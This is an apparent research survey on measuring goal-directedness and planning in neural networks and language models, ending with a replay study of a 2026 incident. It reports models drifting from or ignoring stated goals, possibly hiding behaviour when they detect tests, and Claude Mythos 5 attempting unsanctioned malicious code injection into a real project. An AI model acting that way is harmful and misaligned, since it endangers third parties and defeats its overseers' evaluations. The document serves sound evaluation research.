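This is better evidence than a correlation alone, such as attention heads shifting with the reward, because changing the feature changed the model's behaviour. It is also close to what the causal definition requires, since the feature responded when the model's actions began to have different effects. But Demircan and colleagues trained their autoencoders separately for each task, tested only one family of models, and don't know how the model computes the signal. A correlation of 0.58 also leaves most of the variation unexplained.

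Two further experiments show that a model can use the signal without pursuing reward. In the first, Llama observed the moves of a separate learning program in a grid world and predicted its next move. Switching off four TD-like features made the predictions worse. The second involved no reward. Llama read a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. Switching off one TD-like feature lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

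*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an informal argument for expecting such signals in models that reason step by step. It treats each token as an action and defines the value of an unfinished answer as the probability that the model will finish it correctly. A competent model's choice of next token may then contain information about that value.

### Planned routes in a puzzle game

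A TD error is computed from what has already happened, whereas planning means considering future actions before taking them. The best evidence of planning in a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner can't come out, so the player needs to think ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network trained with rewards for solving these puzzles, with no built-in component for predicting the effects of its moves. The network performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

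Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes were far more accurate than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

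The researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same result, and the network normally took the short one. They then added the probes' directions to its internal values to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. An intervention counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates, in percent, with those for random directions of similar size.

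| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The network's moves therefore depend on the routes that the probes decode. Bush and colleagues think the algorithm resembles a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is more qualitative. In some levels, for example, it seems to start on an obvious route, then switch to a longer one when the first turns out to be blocked.

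This comes closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser than anything in the regression networks, since the network has alternatives to search through and visibly revises them. But nobody has located the objective. The probes predict where the boxes will go, not what makes one arrangement better than another, so they wouldn't distinguish a network that plans to cover targets from one that plans to reach some feature that targets always had in training.

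### Planned words in language models

The early words of a sentence often depend on one that comes later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model has planned such a word. An internal representation of the word must cause the model to produce it later, and also to produce earlier text that prepares for it. Reading the word from the network in advance isn't enough, because a probe can also easily predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though this task requires no planning.

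Researchers gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and a model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over the more common "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The smallest models always chose "a".

Using a method similar to sparse autoencoders, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun that were active before the article. When they set these features to zero, the models got fewer of the "an" cases right. When they multiplied the features by five in cases a model had got wrong, it chose "an" far more often, which didn't happen when they boosted random features. The effect was much weaker when they blocked the noun features from influencing other features, so the models weren't simply treating "accountant" and "an" as similar tokens.

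Planning further ahead is rarer. Earlier, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the rhyme "rabbit" before starting the second line of a couplet, and that changing this representation also changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often represented a rhyme in advance, but seldom adjusted the rest of the line to fit it.

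*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports similar variation after copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see which affected the output. Of the models tested, only Gemma-3-27B had a plan at the line break between the two lines that influenced the output. At about layer 30 of that model, the influence moved from the last word of the first line to the line break. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) likewise separates information about future story events that a probe can read from changes in the story that follow an intervention.

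Planning in Qwen-3 increased with model size, but Hanna and Ameisen examined the inner workings only of models with at most 14 billion parameters. The far larger models now in use may well plan further ahead. Models that write out their reasoning can also plan in that text, which an observer can at least read.

### Fitting a prediction and pursuing an outcome

The word "optimisation" covers two very different things in this research. The office chatbot with the crossed wires shows the difference. Write +1 for the command "up" and −1 for "down", and let the label be the change in temperature that follows. After two "up" commands and two drops of one degree, the context holds the examples (1, −1) and (1, −1). With η = 1, one gradient step from zero gives

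W = (1/2) × (−1 − 1) = −1,

so the predicted effect of "down" is (−1) × (−1) = +1, a rise of one degree. The attention layer has worked out from two disappointing readings that the commands are reversed.

But this doesn't make it send "down". It has only reduced its prediction error and, like the model that predicted the mouse's next move, it doesn't compare actions by their results. To heat the room, the system also has to make this comparison, which is the only one of the two computations that involves an outcome in the world. At 16 degrees with a target of 20, "up" leads to 15 and "down" to 17, so "down" is better.

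The inner learners that von Oswald and colleagues describe adjust an estimate of a rule according to how well it fits data that have already arrived. This procedure does not favour one future over another. The name "mesa-optimiser" can therefore mislead, because Hubinger and colleagues were worried about networks that search for ways to change the world.

The other cases are closer to action. Llama's TD-like signal influenced its choices in a game it had been told to play for reward, and the Sokoban network's plans are about where boxes will end up. A planned rhyme is also an outcome, but it exists only in the model's own text.

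### Why the adaptation criterion doesn't require inner optimisation

A system can adapt to changed consequences without any inner search. The lookup table for the mouse's game meets the criterion just by finding a line and reading out the answer. Trained networks may also use methods that don't resemble textbook optimisation. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer to find rewards in unfamiliar environments from the experience in its context. The transformer stored intermediate results as it read its past experience and looked them up when it had to choose. This strategy matched neither of the two standard types, which are learning values directly from reward and planning with a model of the environment.

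An inner search is not enough either. Suppose a push in Sokoban moved a box two squares instead of one. Bush and colleagues didn't test this, but their network trained only on puzzles with the one-square rule, so its training didn't reward learning how to discover a different one. It would probably keep planning routes for the old rule and failing. It did revise its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, but the board shows the walls at every step and never shows how far a push will move a box. A network that searches well can therefore still depend on retraining when the effects of its actions change, and in that case most of its agency is inherited.

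Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

Inner optimisation can explain why adaptation extends to new cases. The formula for one gradient step computes the answer from the examples, so unlike a lookup table, it works for a slope of 2, −2 or 0.37 whether or not that slope came up in training. The learned search in Sokoban likewise produced plans in levels with more boxes than any in training. There is also a theorem that a system which adapts well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, but a system can have such a model without searching through plans.

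Knowing the algorithm also helps to predict where adaptation will stop. With the examples (10, 20) and (20, 40) and the query 30, the rule is still to double the input, but the layer with η = 0.4 returns

0.2 × (20 × 10 × 30 + 40 × 20 × 30) = 6,000

instead of 60, because its learning rate suits only small inputs. Someone who had tested the layer on a thousand small problems would have had no warning of this, whereas someone who had found the gradient step in its weights would have known to try a large one.

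## Measuring how far a language model pursues a goal

The adaptation criterion is yes-or-no, but a language model may do a task thoroughly when it is the only task and carelessly when it is part of a larger one. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of an outcome explains a system's behaviour. Several groups have tried to measure it, but their scores measure quite different things.

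### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance to define a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). An observer picks a candidate goal, works out how a system with that goal would probably behave, and checks how much better this predicts the system's actual behaviour than assuming that it chooses at random.

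A system can pursue a goal and still make mistakes, so the observer can't simply predict perfect play. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a system could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. The prediction then assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its skill. For a single decision, these policies have the form

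π_β(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ_a′ exp(β · E[U | a′, s]),

where U is the candidate utility and β stands for skill. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. With n actions available at each decision, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))],

summed over all the system's decisions.

Their example is a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right and walks towards it 80% of the time. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With β = ln 2, the predicted chance of walking towards the cheese is 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. This matches the mouse exactly, so no other β does better, and the score is

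0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, because halving β then gives the same policy. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is unlikely to be avoiding the cheese by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

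When the utility is known, a computer only has to find β:

1. Pick a β and compute π_β. If there are several decisions in a row, start from the last and work backwards.
2. Compare the average utility that the system earns with the average that π_β earns.
3. Raise β if the system earns more and lower it if the system earns less. Repeat until the two agree.

Accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this procedure finds the β that maximizes it. When the utility is unknown, the procedure adjusts β together with a utility function, such as a small neural network that assigns a value to every state. This search can miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound.

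MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind blowing towards it. They extended the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time. When the goal was given, the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because many policies reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy pursues it. When the goal was unknown, the score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it was optimised for.

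The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the outcome is the text a model writes, the observer can perfectly predict any model that always writes the same text by assuming its goal is to write that text. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on its own output wouldn't be very informative. The candidate goal has to concern something the text brings about.

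### Why a high score doesn't imply adaptation

MEG scores behaviour in one environment, while the adaptation criterion concerns what would happen in a different one. The small frozen network learned to go right because the cheese was usually there. Going right is the best policy in that environment, so the network scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that goes right because it keeps track of the cheese.

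If we move the cheese to the left, the mouse turns left and again scores 0.69. The network still goes right, which is now the worst available policy, yet it also scores 0.69 on the unsigned measure. The signed measure gives the network −0.69, so it distinguishes the network from the mouse, but only after the cheese has moved.

MacDermott and colleagues recognise this weakness. They suggest measuring MEG after interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues. This could separate goals that keep predicting a system's behaviour from goals that only fitted one environment. They also see two advantages over the earlier procedure. MEG measures how goal-directed a system is instead of only classifying it as an agent or not, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which variables are mechanisms. In the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, that decision can determine whether essentially the same mouse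 counts as an agent.

### How much of its ability a model uses

A mouse with a poor sense of smell will get a low MEG score however much it wants the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of ability by asking how much of what a model can do it actually uses for a given goal. Their formula is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

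where R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of random choices, and R_able is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means that it held nothing back, even if it did the task badly.

The tasks use three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has an error of about 10%. Averaging four readings of the same block halves the typical error.

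| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information Gathering | measure the blocks and stack the two highest |
| Cognitive Effort | given the heights, name the division into two towers that makes the lower one as high as possible |
| Plan and Execute | also build those towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and 20% of updates contain a distracting text |
| Combined | the same as Plan and Execute, but without knowing the heights |

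To estimate R_able for the first task, Everitt and colleagues asked the model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation in which they added errors of this size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed highest, and recorded their true combined height. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17.25 centimetres in the simulation, but its actual towers average 16.8. Its score is then (16.8 − 15)/(17.25 − 15) = 0.8.

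In March and April 2025, the team tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Each model did every task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and the data didn't establish whether these two models scored below 1 on the two tasks that required measuring.

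The clearest result, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so. Context length doesn't fully explain this. When Everitt and colleagues led Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long context, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the steps themselves.

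GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order, but they scored lower on goal-directedness because they did no better than the other models when they had to both plan and build. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a stable trait.

Encouragement had only a modest effect. On Information Gathering, Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. The team reports that even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its abilities allowed. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same model was close to fully goal-directed on this task, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

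The method assumes that a model fully uses its abilities on the small tasks. If it doesn't, R_able is too low and the score too high. The model must also understand how the small tasks fit together, or poor planning will be mistaken for a failure to use its abilities. Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always understood this.

### Mistakes that fit a mistaken map

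A model might also fail because it has a wrong picture of where things are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read that picture from the network. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, text mazes that showed the walls, the goal and the model's position, and it had to reach the goal one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from no walls to dense labyrinths.

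The model chose the optimal step less often as the mazes grew. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its success didn't come from a habit such as heading for one corner. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal steps led towards the key. They suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in games.

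To decode GPT-OSS-20B's internal picture of the map, the researchers trained a small network to predict what was in a square from the model's activations and the square's coordinates. It was right for about 70 to 75% of squares. Its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average. The researchers then worked out the best steps on this decoded map and compared them with the steps the model took.

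| Maze size | Steps optimal in the real maze | Steps optimal on the decoded map | Real mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Average | 86.9 | 82.5 | 57.9 |

More than half of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the maze had matched the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

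That is plausible, but the numbers support it less strongly than they seem to. The model can move in only four directions, and often two of them lead closer to the goal, so many of its mistakes will look correct by chance even on a badly wrong map. The real maze also predicts the model's steps slightly better than the decoded map does, which is odd if the model acts on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing each blurred position to a single square. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but allowing more squares also makes more steps count as correct.

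They also tried to change the model's choices by overwriting its activations, but this worked only when they overwrote every layer at once. The evidence that the map causes the steps is therefore weaker than the evidence for planned routes in the Sokoban network.

The team could also decode the model's upcoming moves. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a decoder correctly predicted the next move 41.5% of the time and the next five moves 7.3% of the time, while guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time. After the reasoning, accuracy for the next move rose to 66.5%, but longer plans became harder to decode. Reasoning seems to turn a rough route into a definite next move.

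### Changing the goal and keeping the context

The useless key distracted the model from a goal that the prompt stated plainly. An experimenter can test how much the stated goal matters by changing it and keeping the rest of the context the same. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, using text simulations of household chores, school science experiments and online shopping.

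In the first test, researchers took 400 moments from the middle of real runs, replaced the task description, which stated the goal, with "xxxx", and told the models that they could ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household simulation, 36.7% in the science simulation and 94.6% in the shop. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in the shop, 920 of them just after writing that the requirements were missing or unclear.

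A model that acts without a stated goal may still be using one, because it can infer a goal from the record of earlier steps. Similarly, a person who takes over a colleague's task with a phone in hand and a safe in front of them can reasonably guess that the phone goes in the safe. In household situations, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time when the record pointed to a particular next step, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. A model that inferred the goal would show this pattern, but so would one that continued a familiar sequence without using a goal.

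The second experiment separates these possibilities better. Liu and colleagues replaced the task with a different one that was complete and achievable, but for which the next step in the original run was wrong. For example, if the original run had chosen blue for a curtain sold in several colours, the new task might be to choose red. They tested seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters while fine-tuning them on successful runs. The table shows the share of responses that repeated the old step, averaged over the seven models.

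| Simulation | Before fine-tuning | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 2.0% | 7.3% | 29.3% |
| Science | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| Shop | 5.3% | 5.5% | 14.8% |

Some of the early rise may come from models learning the answer format, since an unreadable answer counted as no repetition. This is less likely to explain the rise between 20 and 800 updates. Liu and colleagues suggest that the recorded step always suited the task in the training runs, so a model could learn to predict it from the surroundings alone. Even after 800 updates, most responses didn't repeat the old step, so the models still responded to the task. But training that improves a model's performance can also make it less responsive to which task it has been given.

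A model may also state the goal correctly and still not pursue it. The team trained a copy of Qwen3 8B on examples that began by restating the task. In one test, it wrote that two phones belonged in the safe and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. It helped more to penalise the model during training if the recorded response became too predictable under a similar but wrong task. This reduced repetition and raised Qwen3 8B's success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%.

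Larger models can have the same problem over a whole run. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated investment fund for 15 steps with the goal of making money. They then changed the goal in the original instructions to reducing emissions, but left the record of those 15 steps in place. GPT-5.1 and both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept trying to make money, although Sonnet usually switched when it could reason at length first.

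The record can also lead a model away from a goal that hasn't changed. When the newer models worked alone, they kept to their goal for 30 steps despite messages urging them to abandon it. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning took over from an older model that had strayed from the goal, they strayed too. Only GPT-5.1 reliably kept to the goal across these experiments.

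In all of these cases, a model could get a perfect score for goal-directedness as long as its instructions and its record agreed. Only cases where the two conflict can show whether the model is pursuing the goal or continuing the record.

### The objection that goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Their central argument is that behavior doesn't determine how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or just an end to its hunger, and it would behave the same way in each case. One can always add another condition to a goal and get a different goal. This problem arose on the cliff grid, where the search for an unknown utility ranked a narrower goal above the official one.

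The measure also fails in some worlds. If there is no cheese, a mouse desperate for cheese gets the same score as one that is merely wandering. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help measure how far it pursues a goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system. They recommend placing several AI systems in realistic simulations and observing what they do.

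Some of these points are weaker than others. MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of the evidence for a goal, so a score of zero in a world without cheese means only that this world provides no such evidence. An experimenter can often keep the other players' behaviour fixed, as Yang and colleagues did with the opponents in their games. The failed classifier worked from raw weights, which can differ greatly between networks that do the same thing. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether goals can be read from activations while a network is running.

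The point about description is harder to answer. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the opposing view as treating goals as useful heuristics and goal-directedness measures as one more tool. They are partly willing to accept this view, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

The difference between two descriptions of a goal matters only if they predict different behaviour in some situation, and then an experiment can separate them. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese or anything yellow, we can put a yellow brick in one corner and white cheese in the other. Such tests never narrow the possible goals to one, but an operator usually doesn't need them to. An operator who fears that a model will lock administrators out of a server needs to know whether it would find another way to do so if the first were blocked, and "it wants control" and "it wants to keep running" may lead to the same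 prediction. The score is relative to the chosen outcome and environment, much as Abel and colleagues argue for agency in general, but two observers who choose the same ones will compute the same number. Someone using a simulation still has to choose which outcomes to look for.

### Goals from the prompt and goals from the weights

When the prompt supplies the goal, it isn't obvious whose goal the experiment measures. Everitt and colleagues say they assess only the goal in the prompt. Developers also train models to be helpful, keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once may be making little effort to build a tall tower while fully pursuing the goal of finishing quickly.

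A model's MEG score depends on whether the candidate goal may vary with the instruction. Suppose half of a model's prompts tell it to fetch the cheese and half tell it to avoid the cheese, and it always obeys. If the candidate goal concerns only the cheese, it predicts the model's behavior no better than chance, and the score is 0. If the goal may also depend on the instruction, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend for systems that take instructions, the score is 0.69. Across all its prompts, the model has no consistent goal concerning cheese, but it consistently follows instructions, and that disposition comes from its weights.

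In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) traced how a goal from the prompt takes effect inside a model. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lists of small programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and found 122 attention heads whose output carried the next task on the list. They could usually turn this output into a plain English description of the task several tokens before the model began the code for it. When they copied the output into a program in another language, the model usually wrote different code for the same operation, so the output was closer to an aim than to a stored string of text.

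The model appears to keep rereading the task list and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than carrying this aim forward from token to token. A goal of this kind therefore lasts only while the text describing it remains in the context. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task list, the model wrote code for the substituted task about 94% of the time.

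Models may read the stated goal mainly when the rest of the context leaves the next step open. This could explain why the result above seems to conflict with the study by Liu and colleagues, in which models ignored a new task. In the programming lists, the code written so far doesn't show what comes next, so the model has to consult the list. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a phone in the hand and an open drawer suggest a next step without the stated goal.

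A goal that persists across prompts would look different. It would be an outcome that the model promotes whatever its instructions, including instructions that have nothing to do with that outcome. Suppose a prompt names the left or the right room at random, and a useless key lies in one of the rooms, also at random. When the key is in the named room, the model always goes there. When it is in the other room, the model follows the instruction 80% of the time and goes to the key 20% of the time. Overall, it enters the named room 90% of the time and the room with the key 60% of the time, which gives

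- for the named room: 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.69 = 0.37;
- for the key: 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.69 = 0.02.

The model's preference for the key is slight, but no prompt asked for it, so it must come from somewhere else. With only a few prompts, it would be easy to miss or mistake for noise. In a long task with thousands of choices, it could matter a good deal.

Training can produce stronger tendencies of this kind. Sen Sharma and colleagues also examined a model that gave bad advice on unrelated subjects after other researchers had fine-tuned it to give risky financial advice. When a user asked what to do about an annoying husband, the description decoded just before the reply began already included advice to make a drastic change, while the model without this fine-tuning was about to give milder advice. These are individual examples, and the decoded descriptions don't always match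 what a model goes on to write, but the recklessness can't have come from the prompt.

A model can be reckless in everything it writes without trying to bring anything about, so recklessness may not be a goal. Similarly, a model may walk towards keys out of habit or because it is trying to get one. To test this, an experimenter could put the key behind a gate that opens with a lever, vary which lever works, and see whether the model learns to pull the right one under instructions that never mention keys. If it did, and also stopped pulling the levers when none of them opened the gate, that would suggest it was trying to get the key. The mazes of Arghal and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, because the model picked up a key just by walking over it.

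## Testing a deployed system for adaptation to consequences

A frozen model adapts through its context, and in a deployed system other software controls what the context contains. The harness selects which earlier results the model can read, a memory may supply notes from past tasks, and when a long job fills the context, the system usually replaces older text with a summary. To learn how such a system will behave, evaluators should therefore test the model together with its context, memory and tools.

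Short tests on fresh prompts miss most of this adaptation. Suppose a company's assistant can send parcels with either of two tools, Amber and Blue, and always starts with Amber. One version switches to Blue after a run of late parcels, and another never switches. Both would pick Amber on all of ten thousand fresh prompts. Their choices differ only once the context contains such a run, as it probably will after a few days of use.

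### Swapping two tools

The parcel assistant and all its figures below are invented. Its instructions are to get parcels delivered on time. Its tools are named after colours because Austin and colleagues found that a misleading name can outweigh the rewards.

| Tool | Delivered on time | Signed for |
|---|---|---|
| Amber | 80% | 30% |
| Blue | 30% | 80% |

Each parcel is one episode, and the test has four steps:

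1. The software sends 20 practice parcels, ten with each tool in random order, and writes the results into the context in their usual form. The assistant then chooses a tool for the next parcel. Repeat this with 200 newly made records.
2. Swap the tools' effects, so that Amber now works as Blue did and Blue as Amber did. Start again with an empty context, make 200 records under the new rules, and let the assistant choose.
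3. Cut the link from choice to outcome. The software now ignores every request and sends each parcel with a tool drawn at random. A notice explains this, and the record shows both the tool requested and the tool used. Do this once with the original effects and once with the swapped ones.
4. Return to the records from step 1 and change only the stated goal, from on-time delivery to getting a signature.

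Twenty parcels provide enough evidence to identify the faster tool, since a player who counted on-time deliveries and tossed a coin after a tie would pick it in 99% of sessions.

The next table gives the percentage of choices that go to Amber for four imaginary assistants.

| Condition | Pursues the stated goal | Has a fixed habit | Names the tool with the best record | Pursues punctuality whatever the goal |
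|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: original effects | 94 | 90 | 93 | 95 |
| B: swapped effects | 8 | 89 | 9 | 7 |
| C: link cut, original effects | 52 | 90 | 92 | 50 |
| D: link cut, swapped effects | 51 | 90 | 8 | 52 |
| E: original effects, new goal | 10 | 90 | 12 | 93 |

The difference A − B measures how far the choices follow the tools' effects. Some of that may be a reflex that persists when the choice no longer matters, which is what C − D measures. Subtracting one from the other gives

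R = (A − B) − (C − D).

The assistant that pursues the stated goal has R = 0.86 − 0.01 = 0.85. The one with a fixed habit has R = 0.01, because nothing makes it switch from Amber. The assistant that names the tool with the best record looks as adaptive as the first until step 3. It then keeps naming the faster tool even though nobody acts on its answer, so R = 0.84 − 0.84 = 0.

C and D don't have to be near 50%, because an assistant that can't influence anything loses nothing by always asking for Amber. Comparing them only shows whether its request still changes when the effects change. With 200 sessions in each condition, the standard error of R is at most 0.07, so an R above 0.15 is hard to attribute to chance. Real systems will often give intermediate results. Rates of 75%, 40%, 58% and 50% would give R = 0.35 − 0.08 = 0.27, which suggests a moderate response to consequences and a little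 reflex.

The assistant in the last column passes the first three steps with R = 0.90 but fails when the goal changes. It keeps choosing Amber for punctuality when it is instructed to get signatures. This result gives an operator the most reason to worry, because it suggests that the system is pursuing an outcome without any current instruction to do so. The practice record doesn't explain the result well either, since the software made all of the practice choices and used both tools equally often.

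### Missed adaptation

An assistant that stays with Amber after the swap may not have detected the change. To check, the experimenter can copy the session and ask the copy which tool is now faster. If the copy answers "Amber", the assistant didn't detect the change, perhaps because a summary omitted the evidence. If the copy answers "Blue" while the original session still sends parcels with Amber, the model can extract the fact from its context but isn't acting on it.

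With the balanced record, the assistant also doesn't need to explore. In a second version of the test, the assistant also makes the choices for the practice parcels. If it never tries Blue, it will look like the assistant with a fixed habit. Weak exploration is only mildly reassuring, because many deployed assistants may share one memory, and then a single accidental use of Blue can inform all of them.

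A long record of the tools' old effects can delay the system's switch in behavior, so an operator whose system has been running for months should also swap the tools partway through a record of realistic length.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and could then hide a response it would show in ordinary use or produce one it would not. None of the controls above removes this problem. The only remedy is to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

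### Apparent adaptation

A model that only copies past choices can appear to respond to consequences. Suppose the memory keeps only successful deliveries. It holds about eight Amber parcels and three Blue ones under the original effects, and about three Amber and eight Blue after the swap. A model that copies a random entry will pick Amber about 73% of the time before the swap and 27% after it, without comparing any outcomes. If the memory stores the tool requested, cutting the link doesn't reveal the copying, because both tools then succeed equally often and the copier's preference disappears. The four-step test uses a complete record with ten parcels for each tool, so a copier would have no preference even before the swap.

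This result is still evidence of adaptation. The memory selects what worked and the model repeats it, so together they adapt to which tool is faster. The system has passed the test, but the model inside it hasn't. The distinction matters when the company moves the model to a different memory or puts a different model behind the same memory.

Obedience can also cause false positives. A line such as "use Blue this week" would make the assistant switch whatever the tools did, and some harnesses update tool descriptions automatically, which could have the same effect. The notices and descriptions must therefore be identical in steps 1 and 2. The change of goal in step 4 is an instruction, so we hope to find some obedience there. To check that the assistant also uses the tools' effects, the experimenter can repeat step 4 with the effects swapped, so that Amber is the right choice for signatures.

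### A replay of a real incident

Researchers have carried out part of such a test on a real system. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines a serious incident in July 2026 at the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government. During a hacking exercise against a simulated network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the safeguards against cyberattacks, and that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

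During the exercise, the model wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If this mistake explained the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, tested this by restarting the model shortly before the attack, with simulated tools and no internet connection. The system's summary of its earlier work had used misleading words for real people, such as "persona", so they first made the wording neutral. They then added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

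The additions to the summary didn't lower the attack rate. With all 16 additions, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet with about four or more, when the researchers stopped at the same point and asked, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With an explicit section telling it not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

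The additions changed what the model's context implied about one consequence of its actions, the harm to a real person. The attack would have reached the same target in the same way. The model's choice stayed the same, so the experiment found no causal arrow from that harm to the policy. A weak one may exist, because if the model stopped in 11% of runs on average, 25 runs without a stop would still occur about one time in twenty. But an effect that small would do little to protect the maintainer.

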